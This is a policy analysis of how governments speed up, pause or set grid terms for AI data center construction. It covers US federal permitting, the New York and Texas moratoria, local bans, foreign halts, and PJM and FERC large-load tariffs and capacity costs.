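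Besides clean energy, grid investment and tax commitments, Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest asking developers to pay for new power plants, bring their own backup power, or agree to use less electricity when the grid is strained. They prefer such deals to subsidies because, they argue, the industry is already profitable enough to build without public money.

An offer to speed up a project helps only if the government controls the step that is holding it up. In the UAE, officials can tell state-owned utilities to put a data center first. An American project may need approval from a local government, a utility and a regional grid operator, and it may also have to wait more than two years for a large transformer. If the transformer is what's delaying the project, getting a county permit six months sooner won't help the developer finish earlier.

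Moving one project to the front of a queue can also push others back. If the grid has no spare capacity, selling priority only shifts the delay from one developer to another. Fees can help by removing speculative applications. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite industry insiders who say that about two-thirds of data center power requests disappear when developers have to pay.

A government that earns money from a fast lane also has less reason to improve the ordinary process, which hospitals and housing projects may depend on. Any government that sells speed has to secure the investor's commitments before it gives up its leverage, for example by writing them into the grid connection contract.

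### Where the model is weak

Much of the information needed to settle these questions is private, including the rents that companies' largest customers pay, so Phillips-Robins and colleagues relied mostly on public prices and industry interviews. They describe their conclusions as tentative and trust the trends more than any single figure.

The $10 billion valuation is probably one of the weaker numbers. It includes the eventual sale of the site, which is worth about four years of average earnings in today's money. Those earnings are before depreciation, so they leave out the cost of replacing chips, and after twelve years the buyer would need new chips almost immediately. A lower sale price would reduce the dollar cost of delay, and so the amount a government could ask for in return for speed, but the percentage loss would stay about the same.

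How long chips last is another large uncertainty. Epoch AI calculates that a gigawatt site would cost about $13 billion a year if its computing equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven. For a 100-megawatt site, the difference is about $600 million a year, which is more than the one-time cost of a year's delay.

The order of the levers also reflects American conditions. Industrial electricity in the United Kingdom costs about three times as much as in the United States. In the model, paying British prices would cost an American site about $880 million, while the ten extra months a British project takes would cost about $450 million. If data centers pay those industrial prices, cheaper power could improve British competitiveness more than faster connections. Large tax changes can matter too. India has announced a 20-year tax holiday for foreign data center operators, which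 the ranking leaves out. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say it could lift India above the United States under optimistic assumptions.

The country ranking is fragile because the model uses the same revenue for every country. When Phillips-Robins and colleagues checked Amazon's and Google's prices for an older generation of chips, most countries were within 10 percent of one another, but South Korea's prices were 23 percent higher. Since 5 percent more revenue is worth more than twice the UAE's lead, ordinary price differences could change the ranking. If those prices also apply to large customers, South Korea might rank near the top despite its slow grid.

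The model's 100-megawatt site is also small, since the largest data center in March 2026 was about ten times as large. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that most costs grow in proportion to size, in which case a year's delay at a gigawatt site would cost about $5.4 billion. However, larger sites are harder to connect to the grid and to power with their own generators. The model also values computing power at its rental price, which doesn't include what a frontier developer gains by releasing a better AI model before its competitors. For OpenAI or Anthropic, a delay could therefore cost much more than these figures, while a charge would matter less by comparison.

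The model can help predict where a company will build, but it is little help in predicting how much the industry will build in total. It compares the same data center in ten places and sets no limit on the world's supply of chips or capital. If chips are the scarce input, a delay in Virginia may send them to Texas or Finland. If sites with power are scarce, the same delay could reduce how much compute comes online that year. If every country adopted the same charge, developers would have no reason to move, and at the profits the model assumes, most would pay it and build anyway.

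## What happens when governments speed up or halt construction?

A government that issues permits can change a data center's opening date without taxing or funding the project. Since July 2025, the US federal government has tried to shorten the wait for approval. New York, Texas and nearly 500 local governments have instead stopped giving approvals, at least for a time.

### Faster federal permits

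Executive Order 14318, which President Trump signed in July 2025, covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with the power plants and lines that serve them. A project qualifies if its sponsor commits at least $500 million. The order works mainly through the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a 1970 law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions, including the permits and loans they give. A full study can take years, but an agency can skip it for types of action that normally do little harm. These exemptions are called categorical exclusions, and the order told agencies to find or write ones that fit data centers. It also told them to presume that a loan or grant covering less than half of a project's cost needs no study.

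Most data centers never needed a federal environmental review, because a company that builds on private land usually gets its permits from a county and a state, as Crusoe did at Abilene. Exclusions from federal review matter more where a site disturbs wetlands, which can require a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, or where the government owns the land, because leasing it is itself a federal decision.

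The order also told the Interior, Energy and Defense Departments to offer land. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. It had earlier aimed to have data centers running on such land by the end of 2027. A company that leases federal land can often avoid county zoning, but it still has to find electricity and, if it burns gas, get a state air permit.

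It's too early to say whether any of this has worked. Carnegie estimates that an American project takes 24 months, so a site approved on the day Trump signed the order would open in July 2027. The five largest data centers now running are all on private land, and work at Abilene began a year before the order.

TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* reports that the Senate voted 62 to 33 for a bill that would shorten environmental reviews and require large data centers to pay more toward the grid. The Senate's version exempts federal loans, loan guarantees and some pipeline expansions from the National Environmental Policy Act. The environmental group Earthjustice objects that agencies would lose the chance to consider alternative projects. Senator Angus King of Maine voted for the bill but said he disliked parts of it.

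### Britain's AI Growth Zones

In January 2025, the British government announced AI Growth Zones, where it promises developers quicker planning decisions and help with a grid connection. It looked for sites that could draw at least 500 megawatts by 2030. Within a year it had named five zones, in Oxfordshire, north-east England, North Wales, South Wales and Lanarkshire in Scotland.

Some of the investment credited to the zones would probably have come anyway. The investment firm Blackstone announced its £10 billion campus near Blyth, in the north-eastern zone, in 2024, and the county council approved it six months before the zone existed. OpenAI planned to put part of its Stargate UK program in the same zone but paused the program in April 2026, citing energy costs and regulation. Faster planning decisions would not lower Britain's high industrial electricity prices.

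The zones can't be judged on results yet because no sites are finished. Carnegie estimates that a British project takes 34 months, so even one approved on the day the zones were announced would open in November 2027.

### New York's two moratoria

Both houses of New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4, 2026. The bill combines provisions from at least four earlier bills by Kristen Gonzalez, chair of the state Senate's technology committee (Casper, 2026, *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*). Governor Kathy Hochul didn't sign it, and on July 14 she instead issued Executive Order 62, which made New York the first state with a statewide moratorium. One of her staff called the bill complicated and said an order was the fastest way to act while talks with the legislature continued.

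The law firm summaries *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (Foley & Lardner, 2026) and *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (DLA Piper, 2026) show how much narrower the order is.

| | Legislature's bill | Governor's order |
|---|---|---|
| Size that triggers the pause | 20 megawatts | 50 megawatts |
| What stops | New data center permits | Discretionary environmental permits from one state agency |
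| When it ends | After one year | When the state finishes an environmental study, with no fixed date |
| Projects that may proceed | Those already under construction | Those whose applications the agency had declared complete |
| Lasting rules | Separate electricity and water rates, renewable power, labor standards, payments to host communities | None yet, though agencies must study several |

Hochul has said the study will take about a year. Both measures exempt data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. The order doesn't affect local permits, so a project that needs no discretionary permit from the state's Department of Environmental Conservation can go ahead.

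Developers may find other ways around the order. Brent Gilfedder, a lawyer at King & Spalding, expects some to shrink their projects to between 30 and 49 megawatts, and he and other lawyers expect investment to move to other states. *New York's Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses* (Getlen, 2026) collects these predictions, but nobody has yet measured how many projects left.

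The order mostly stops proposed data centers. Cleanview counted only nine large data centers operating in New York, with a combined 205 megawatts, compared with more than 17,000 megawatts in Virginia. Developers had plans for another 9,797 megawatts in New York.

Hochul has until the end of the year to sign or veto the stricter bill (WXXI News, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, 2026). She had done neither by December 2, when Gonzalez and others held a rally (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough*, 2026).

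Maine had nearly acted first. Its legislature approved an 18-month pause on data centers above 20 megawatts. Governor Janet Mills agreed with lawmakers on much of the policy but vetoed it in April 2026 because they wouldn't exempt a redevelopment project in the town of Jay. Maine still ended its tax incentives for data centers and set up an advisory council, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026).

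### Texas stops and restarts

In August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center waiting to connect to the grid run by ERCOT, the state's main grid operator. He halted approvals of new connections until the audit was done. ERCOT's queue held requests for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand the grid had ever served, and about 90 percent of the new requests were for data centers.

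The energy research firm BloombergNEF calculated that the pause affected almost 49.8 gigawatts of projects, about a fifth of the American pipeline. More than 70 percent of the projects were at an early stage, and only about 1.2 gigawatts of that kind of capacity was due to start up in ERCOT's territory between the second quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027. The firm estimates that data centers could lose up to $8 billion in revenue over that period, according to Utility Dive.

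A developer could at first have avoided a grid pause by generating its own power. On September 21, Abbott largely removed that option by telling the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to stop issuing permits too, including the air permits that gas plants need. The campaign groups FracTracker and Public Citizen found that within days the commission had mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired projects meant for data centers. Kern (2026) recounts in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase Project* that Abbott's press secretary insisted no permits had been approved. The commission said it suspended those permits, and it shut down its automated filing system so that staff would see every application on paper.

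Abbott lost his election on November 3. Two weeks later the commission resumed normal reviews of environmental permits for data centers, because ERCOT had finished collecting information about the data centers' effects on communities. The pause on grid connections stayed in place. ERCOT had answers from 93 percent of 465 projects but had not published any findings. It planned to report on December 10, a week before the state's utility regulators were due to discuss the results, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The first permit after the restart appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion data center at Starbase.

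Texas delayed permits for about two months and ended the delay before anyone could use the audit to write conditions. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a new moratorium from January 19, to last until the legislature passes protections. Republicans still control the state Senate, by 19 seats to 12, so she'll need their votes to pass the protections that would end it.

### How much capacity do pauses delay?

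According to *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas 2026), nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause. Those states hold 158.6 gigawatts of planned data centers, 41 percent of the national total. But a lot of planned capacity will never be built, even without a pause, because developers file requests in several places before they have a customer.

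The consultancy Rystad Energy tried to exclude those speculative projects from its forecast, and it expects American developers to add 121 gigawatts from 2027 to 2030. Its *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) estimates that a renewed Texas pause lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 gigawatts of that, or about five weeks of national construction at the forecast's average pace. If the pauses lasted another year, the country would have about 170 gigawatts at the end of 2029 instead of 177.

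The estimate is low because only 16 percent of the capacity Rystad expects still needs approval. Slow construction already delays nearly a third of the capacity Rystad expects for 2027 and 2028 beyond its planned year, far more than the pauses do. Developers can also apply early for a stormwater permit and clear land before Hinojosa takes office.

These forecasts deserve some caution because BloombergNEF and Rystad disagree about how much Texas will build. BloombergNEF expected ERCOT to gain only about 8.25 gigawatts of data centers through 2030, less than the 10 gigawatts or more that Rystad thinks longer pauses would delay.

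### Local bans and the courts

Nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or ban on data centers by October 7, 2026, according to Denver7's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). WFAE's *Mooresville approves 12-month moratorium on new data center projects* (2026) reports that 56 other North Carolina municipalities already had a moratorium when Mooresville adopted its own in November. Even Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centers, voted in September to pause new applications.

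Voters in 38 local jurisdictions across ten states voted on at least 41 data center measures in November and approved nearly every moratorium among them, according to The National's *Democrats' midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026).

Most local governments that pause data center construction want time to write standards (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*), but others use the pause as a first step toward a ban. Moreno Valley, California, adopted a 45-day moratorium in November because state law requires hearings and a planning review before a city can permanently ban a land use. Its council will then consider banning large data centers. Neighboring Riverside got a similar result without a moratorium by reaffirming zoning rules that don't list data centers as a permitted use (KVCR News, 2026, *Moreno Valley, Riverside take steps to restrict data center development*).

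Developers have sued over several of these measures, and a client alert on Mondaq describes three cases. After Hill County became the first Texas county to adopt a moratorium, a developer demanded $100 million in damages, arguing that Texas counties generally have no zoning power. The county withdrew the moratorium after two weeks, replaced it with a development checklist and paid $100,000 toward the developer's legal fees.

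In Chatham County, North Carolina, another developer says it spent more than $11 million on a 750-megawatt project after the county confirmed in writing that the site's zoning allowed it. The developer argues that this gave it a vested right that a later moratorium can't take away. In Imperial County, California, a developer is challenging an emergency moratorium, arguing that public opposition alone isn't an immediate threat to health or safety. In July, the judge asked the county to identify the irreparable harm that justified the moratorium.

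Courts have issued few rulings on data center moratoria so far. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) argues that courts would almost certainly strike down a permanent ban because it excludes a lawful use of land, but state laws vary widely. A county's temporary pause is more likely to survive a legal challenge if state law authorizes it, the county follows the required procedure, and the county puts evidence of harm on the record.

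Local opposition can end individual projects. In July 2026, the developer QTS gave up a planned 2,100-acre data center site near the Manassas battlefield in Virginia after protests and lawsuits, S&P Global reports. A national effect is harder to find, because capacity under construction in the United States rose 48 percent between December 2025 and June 2026, while local moratoria were spreading. That figure predates the New York and Texas pauses and mostly reflects projects approved earlier, so the effect of the halts may not appear in construction data until 2027 or 2028.

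### Singapore, Dublin and Amsterdam

Three older halts have lasted long enough to show their effects. They are natural experiments, in which governments changed the rules in one place while nearby places kept theirs, though other things changed too.

Singapore stopped approving new data centers from 2019 until January 2022, because existing ones used about 7 percent of its electricity and the island has little room for renewable power. Sites that already had approval went ahead, and their owners gained from the shortage as vacancy fell below 2 percent, according to the property firm CBRE. The government then held a competition for new capacity and in 2023 awarded about 80 megawatts to four bidders. It required a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or less, so cooling and other overheads may add at most 30 percent to the electricity the computers use. In 2024 it promised at least 300 megawatts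 more.

Developers went to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. The market tracker DC Byte counted about 10 megawatts of data center capacity there in 2021 and more than 1,300 by 2024, including sites still planned or under construction. Johor had cheap land and power and was close enough to serve Singapore's customers with almost no extra delay.

This is the clearest known case of leakage, but the moratorium explains only part of Johor's growth. Most of that growth came after Singapore had lifted the halt, during a worldwide AI boom, and 80 megawatts could not have held the projects that Johor attracted. Singapore's continued rationing probably mattered more than the halt itself. Johor has since become more selective too, and a committee it set up in 2024 turned down about 30 percent of applications in its first months.

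When Dublin's grid ran short of capacity, Ireland's utility regulator told the grid operator, EirGrid, in November 2021 to weigh each new data center's effect on the local network. EirGrid signaled that it would offer data centers no new connections around Dublin until about 2028. Data centers' electricity use kept rising anyway because companies with existing connection agreements kept filling their buildings. Their share of Ireland's metered electricity rose from 14 percent in 2021 to 22 percent in 2024, according to the country's statistics office.

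Some developers asked for gas connections to generate their own power. A project that does this stays in Dublin but shifts its demand from the electricity grid to the gas network, which may be worse for the climate. In December 2025, new rules replaced the informal halt. A new data center must provide enough generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match its demand, and must eventually cover 80 percent of its annual use with additional Irish renewable power.

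Amsterdam and the adjoining municipality of Haarlemmermeer stopped new data centers for a year in July 2019. Amsterdam then allowed them only in named districts, limited their total growth until 2030, and required a power usage effectiveness of 1.2. Developers had already been building the largest sites on cheaper land further north. When Meta proposed one at Zeewolde, east of the city, the national government halted very large data centers for nine months in 2022 and later restricted them to two northern areas. Meta dropped the project. In 2025 Amsterdam said it would accept no data centers beyond those it had already approved.

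All three places lifted their first halt but imposed conditions on efficiency, location or power supply, and they continued to ration new sites. An American developer facing a one-year moratorium might reasonably plan for stricter rules after it ends.

### What a pause buys and what it costs

Developers object to a halt mainly because it creates uncertainty. Lenders and tenants commit to a site years before it opens, and the New York lawyer Nina Roket argues that they will go to another state if they can't tell what the rules will be. She wants the state to write its rules while construction continues. A year's delay also destroys value, whereas the money from a fee goes to someone else. Some developers, such as the one in Chatham County, can also argue that a halt is unfair because they spent money based on what officials had told them.

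Host communities can also lose income. Virginia's legislative auditors estimate that data centers support 74,000 jobs and add $9.1 billion a year to the state's economy. Oracle representatives say that Abilene will collect about $30 million a year even after its tax abatement, and the city's sales tax revenue through May was 34 percent higher than in the same period the previous year. Oracle puts the number of permanent jobs there at 1,000, while The Texas Tribune reported that about 100 people would be needed to run the campus.

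Residents can also point to Abilene, where rents are up nearly 50 percent, according to Kern, which is good for landlords but hard on tenants. Neighbors live with noise, exhaust and pressure on water supplies, and they can't undo a data center once it's running. Local Progress' *No Buildout For Billionaires* (2026), a guide for local officials who want to restrict data centers, argues that developers count on getting approval before a community can assess the risks. Cheylynda Barnard, the councilwoman who proposed Moreno Valley's moratorium, thinks a city has to decide before a developer arrives. A moratorium gives a small planning office time to catch up with a very large company and puts the burden of waiting on the developer.

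The argument for a pause is strongest when officials use the time to write rules. New York's order lasts until a defined study is finished, and agencies are working on community benefits and grid costs in the meantime. But the order has no fixed end date, so developers can't plan. Setting one and protecting projects that already have approval would address many of the developers' objections while still giving officials time to write rules.

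How much leakage matters depends on the goal. A town that wants to avoid noise and exhaust has succeeded even if the data center opens 50 miles away, though it may bother people there instead. But a state that wants to protect its grid gains less from a halt if the project moves to a neighboring state on the same regional grid.

### Can a halt serve AI safety?

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act on March 25, 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York followed with an identical House bill on June 24. The bills would stop construction of new data centers nationwide "until legislation is enacted that safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence."

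Companies that oppose federal safety rules now benefit when Congress fails to pass any. Under the bill's moratorium, construction would stay frozen until Congress acted, so the industry would have a strong reason to accept a law. It might also push for the weakest law that could end the halt. The bill has little chance for now, since Trump has spent two years promoting the buildout and could veto it.

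A national halt would at least prevent developers from avoiding it by moving projects to another state. Whether they moved projects abroad would depend heavily on chip exports, which the US government already licenses, and on how fast other countries could supply power.

State and local halts are poorly suited to AI safety. New York sets its threshold in megawatts, whatever the servers are used for, so the same rule applies to a video-streaming site and a frontier developer's training cluster. The state will lift the pause when it has finished studying power, water, air and noise, regardless of what AI models can do by then. Safety campaigners who support such a halt get some delay but have no say in the conditions that replace it.

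Even a national halt on construction would leave existing data centers running, and their owners could still replace old chips with faster ones. If compute became scarce, a frontier developer could also shift some of it from serving customers to training.

A long halt would still limit how far developers could scale up, and governments can see building sites much more easily than training runs. A construction halt therefore has some value as a way to gain time, if it covers the whole country and lasts for years. The pauses that states have adopted or promised so far are much smaller, and Rystad's longer scenario would leave the United States with only 4 percent less capacity at the end of 2029.

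## Can electricity rules decide who builds and who pays?

Electricity regulators can set the terms on which a data center joins the grid instead of halting its construction. They usually write special terms for large loads, which are single sites that draw a lot of electricity, often 50 megawatts or more. These terms determine how much of the cost of new power lines and plants other customers pay, and sometimes which developer gets power first.

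### How a data center gets onto a household's bill

A utility recovers its network spending from its customers over decades, plus a return for its investors. Suppose a utility with 500,000 customers spends $100 million on a substation and lines for a 300-megawatt data center. This adds $12 million a year to what it has to collect. If the data center opens and pays $12 million a year in network charges, nobody else pays extra. If it pays more, it helps cover the cost of the old network and other bills can fall. But if the developer cancels after the utility has finished the work, the utility still collects the $12 million a year from its customers, which comes to $24 each.

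Long-distance lines can spread costs much further. PJM Interconnection runs the grid in Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois. Between 2024 and 2026, it advanced about $22 billion of new transmission projects, mainly because of data centers in Northern Virginia, Pennsylvania, Ohio and Illinois. *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*, by the newsletter writer Phillips, cites that total from the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, a state agency that represents electricity customers. By the office's count, PJM's rules assign Maryland $2 billion of the capital cost of such projects, though hardly any of the data centers are there.

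PJM also holds capacity auctions, in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year. It uses a demand forecast to decide how much capacity to buy, and every plant receives the same price, so when forecast demand outgrows supply, customers pay more for existing plants as well as new ones. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2024 to $269.92 the year after. It reached $325 in the July 2026 auction, which covers 2028–29.

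At $325, a household that uses two kilowatts at the busiest hour accounts for about $20 a month of capacity costs, compared with less than $2 at the old price. Its bill may rise by less than the difference, because many suppliers bought power in advance.

### The dispute over what data centers have cost

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, checks whether PJM's prices are competitive. It attributes $29.4 billion of the capacity costs from the last four auctions to forecast data center demand, according to Phillips in *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs*. That is 46 percent of the total, or about $440 for each of the region's 67 million people, though businesses pay much of it.

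PJM's board accepts that data centers are a root cause of the shortage and the higher prices, but it disagrees with the monitor and consumer advocates from five states about the remedy. They want PJM to take data centers out of the forecast before the next auction, scheduled for December 9–15, 2026. The monitor warns that including data centers could add another $5–10 billion to costs. PJM answers that its last two auctions already bought too little capacity to meet its reliability standard, and that the price cap will keep costs from rising above current levels.

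The cap holds costs down. PJM calculated that without it, the July price would have been $554.72 and the total cost $29.7 billion instead of $16.4 billion. But high prices have brought in few new plants so far. The July auction attracted 525 megawatts of new or upgraded generation and fell 6,831 megawatts short of what PJM wanted, so most of the money goes to the owners of existing plants.

The forecasts also look much weaker than they did in July. After utilities lowered their estimates of large loads, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said PJM might need to buy as little as 630 megawatts to fill the gap (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). If the lower estimates are right, customers have been paying scarcity prices partly for data centers that won't arrive on time.

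The evidence outside the capacity auctions is more mixed. Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (2025) that average prices tended to rise less between 2019 and 2024 in states where demand grew more, because more customers shared the fixed costs. Their data end before PJM's price jump reached bills. Virginia's legislative auditors concluded in 2024 that data centers were paying the full cost of serving them, but that further growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical Dominion Energy household's costs by 2040. Data centers can lower other customers' bills while the grid has spare capacity, but raise them once the utility has to expand it.

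### Minimum payments and deposits

A large-load tariff is a set of prices and contract terms for very large electricity customers. Ohio's utility regulator approved a well-known one for AEP Ohio in July 2025. New data centers above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they signed up for, even if they use less. The obligation lasts up to 12 years, including a four-year ramp-up period. Developers must also show that they can make these payments, and they must pay an exit fee if they cancel.

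In the example of the $100 million upgrade, a data center that used only half its planned power would still owe about $10.2 million of the $12 million a year once it had ramped up. The other customers would pay 30 cents a month each instead of a dollar. But substations and lines can last 40 years, so if the data center left after its 12-year contract, other customers would have to pay the rest of the bill.

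After the tariff took effect, AEP Ohio reported that data center requests had dropped from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Speculative requests probably accounted for much of the drop. Removing them improves forecasts and keeps the utility from building for customers who were unlikely to come.

The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central plains, has proposed a longer commitment. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) explains that customers across the region would share at most $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million of an upgrade's cost, whichever is less, so the $25 million limit applies to any site above 50 megawatts. The data center would owe the other $75 million of the $100 million upgrade in the example. It would pay over as many as 40 years and provide financial security in case it failed.

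### Bringing power or accepting cuts

Deposits pay for wires but don't increase the supply of electricity. A regulator can also require a data center to add new generating capacity, by building a power plant or signing a contract that gets someone else to build one. A contract with an existing plant would only divert electricity from other buyers.

A data center that can cut its power use when the grid is strained needs less new generation. Grids have spare capacity in most hours and run short in a few, during heat waves or cold snaps. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that American grids could absorb 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut their yearly consumption by 0.25 percent, the equivalent of about 22 hours of complete shutdown. The estimate leaves out limits on transmission lines, so the capacity available at any given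 site could be much lower.

A grid operator can offer an earlier connection to users that can cut their electricity use when instructed. PJM has proposed three services that would let a data center start sooner if it can make the cut within five minutes of an instruction. The first failure to do so would bring a 120-day suspension, and the second would end the service.

Leaving chips idle loses a data center far more revenue than it saves in electricity. On the Carnegie Endowment's revenue assumptions, a new 100-megawatt site running at full capacity earns around $2,700 per megawatt-hour, while the electricity costs $75. A data center will therefore accept short, rare power cuts to open a year earlier, but it won't switch off whenever power gets a little more expensive. SPP's proposed Price Adaptive Load Service would cut its users' power to zero whenever local prices rose above $25 per megawatt-hour,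 which probably suits cryptocurrency miners better than AI companies.

### Texas's Senate Bill 6

Texas combined several of these tools in Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025. The law covers new users of 75 megawatts or more, which must pay at least $100,000 for the initial study, prove that they control the site, and disclose whether they have filed a similar request elsewhere in the state. Sites that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut them off when a power shortage forces it to disconnect customers. In an emergency, ERCOT may tell sites with large backup generators to run them or use less power.

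The study fee is small even for a speculative developer, and it didn't prevent the huge queue that led Abbott to order his audit in August 2026. The law left the state's utility regulator to write the tougher financial requirements, so the queue doesn't yet show whether the law as a whole works.

Senate Bill 6 also required the regulator to reconsider how Texans share the cost of transmission. Under the existing method, a large customer's share depends on its demand in four 15-minute intervals a year, the peak interval of each month from June through September. A data center that predicts those intervals and switches to its own generators can avoid most of the charge, although it uses the lines all year. Switching helps the grid at the peak, but under this method it also shifts the cost of the lines onto customers who can't do the same.

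### Why federal regulators turned down PJM's plan

Texas could write these rules by itself because most of its grid lies outside federal jurisdiction. In most of the country, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, while states regulate what utilities charge their customers. Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC in October 2025 to regulate how large loads connect to the transmission system.

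FERC took a more cautious route on June 18, 2026, when it ordered six regional grid operators to justify their existing rules for large loads or propose new ones. Sorg and Paullin (2026) report in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that this fell short of what the Trump administration wanted. Advocates from five states complained that the order for PJM didn't settle who pays for upgrades to the shared network.

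PJM wanted to make new large loads bring their own capacity or risk losing power first in a shortage. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9. Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026) reports that the commission found the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory. PJM kept only a registry of large loads. According to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*, FERC commissioner David Rosner agreed that data centers without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers but said state regulators had to write that rule.

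PJM's capacity price was the same across the whole region in July, so Maryland's customers pay more when Virginia adds data centers. A state that writes strict rules may lose projects to a neighbor and still pay for the shortage those projects cause. Each state would be better off if all of them wrote strict rules, but PJM can't require them to do so.

### PJM's stalled purchase of backup capacity

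PJM also planned a one-time purchase to fill the 6,831-megawatt gap. It would sign contracts of up to 15 years with new plants, at an average price of no more than $555 per megawatt-day. Filling the whole gap at that price would cost almost $1.4 billion a year. The plants would have until the year starting in June 2032 to begin operating, four years after the shortage that prompted the purchase.

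On September 29, the day before bidding was due to open, FERC accepted the basic design but suspended it for five months. National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction* calls the division of costs probably the most important open issue. PJM wanted to charge local utility areas according to their near-term growth, but its measure might have missed data centers already in its baseline forecast. FERC also questioned why electricity suppliers should have to post $1.5 million of collateral per megawatt.

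How costs are divided matters a lot to individual households. Maryland's consumer advocate estimated that the original plan would cost Potomac Edison households up to $10.63 a month and Baltimore Gas and Electric households up to 39 cents. Both figures assume that residential customers pay the entire cost.

PJM (2026) filed a revised plan on October 29 and hopes to open bidding on March 1, 2027. The plan would allocate costs according to the growth in large loads between the summer of 2026 and the forecast for 2028–29. More of the charge would then fall on the areas that cause the costs, but a state would still have to make sure that the utility bills its data centers and not its households. The revision also gives utilities a reason to forecast low, since a higher forecast would raise their bill. This may make forecasts more accurate, or it may lead utilities to underestimate demand instead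 of exaggerating it.

### What the six operators proposed in November

All six operators have now answered the June orders. Holland & Knight describes the filings as similar in direction but different in method, with no national tariff in sight.

| Grid operator | Area | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| PJM | 13 states and Washington, D.C. | Joint studies of power plants and large loads; earlier connection for sites that can cut their use |
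| SPP | Central plains | A limit on how much of an upgrade other customers pay for |
| MISO | Much of the Midwest and part of the South | Standard contracts to recover upgrade costs; a public dashboard |
| NYISO | New York | Separate services for users who need constant power, accept cuts or take nothing from the grid |
| CAISO | Most of California | Temporary flexible connections, with local utilities in the lead |
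| ISO-NE | New England | New supply from users who want constant power; exit fees |

New England's proposal includes a duty similar to the one FERC had just rejected for PJM. It ties the duty to a transmission service, which FERC regulates, but FERC will have to decide whether this avoids the same jurisdictional objection.

None of this will speed up connections soon. PJM says its new process would take 12 months and should be twice as fast as the current one. But it doesn't expect to accept the first applications until late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA. So the first results would come around the end of 2028.

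### The White House pledge and the House bill

The White House has also asked companies to join its voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which data center developers commit to build or buy their own power supply. By the administration's count, the signatories include hundreds of utilities, along with dozens of data center operators and AI developers, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Passes Bill to Curb Data Center Energy Costs* (2026).

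The pledge is voluntary, but the Energy Department invoked it in October when urging PJM to charge the costs of its backup purchase to the large loads responsible. The department also wanted PJM to track whether each project was late, smaller than planned or cancelled. Howland lists Dominion, Exelon, FirstEnergy and American Electric Power among the signatories in PJM's area. Households can't sue over a broken promise, so the pledge will protect their bills only where regulators write it into a tariff or contract.

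In September 2026, the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3 and sent it to the Senate. The bill sets a standard under which data centers of at least 100 megawatts would pay the full extra cost of serving them and provide financial guarantees before construction starts. But according to ConsumerAffairs' *House passes bill aimed at shielding consumers from data center electricity costs*, state regulators would only have to consider the standard, generally within two years, and could then reject it. Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico called this "basically a voluntary structure." States can also act without such a law, as Ohio did when it adopted its tariff.

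### Who can afford the rules

Large deposits favor companies with a lot of cash. The collateral PJM first proposed, $1.5 million per megawatt, is about 3 percent of the $44 million per megawatt that Epoch AI estimates for a finished site. A hyperscaler could easily cover that if its supplier passed the requirement on. A small developer without a tenant would have to borrow against an unbuilt building, and might have to sell the site to a richer company.

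Electricity rules can change who owns the buildout while barely affecting its size, because even doubling the price of electricity only slightly reduces a project's value. Removing speculative requests for grid connections may even speed up the remaining projects. Regulators who worry about concentrated ownership could accept a signed lease or a bank guarantee instead of cash, but a guarantee also costs more for a company with a weaker credit rating.

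Like New York's moratorium, these tariffs are based on megawatts, regardless of what the servers do. Rewarding flexibility may favor training slightly, because a developer can save a training run's progress and resume later, while customers using a model expect immediate answers. But electricity is too small a share of the total cost for this to influence which models developers train.

### On-site gas as a way around the rules

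A developer can avoid some of these conditions by generating its own electricity, as Crusoe did at Abilene to save time. If the site has no grid connection, grid tariffs and capacity charges don't apply to it.

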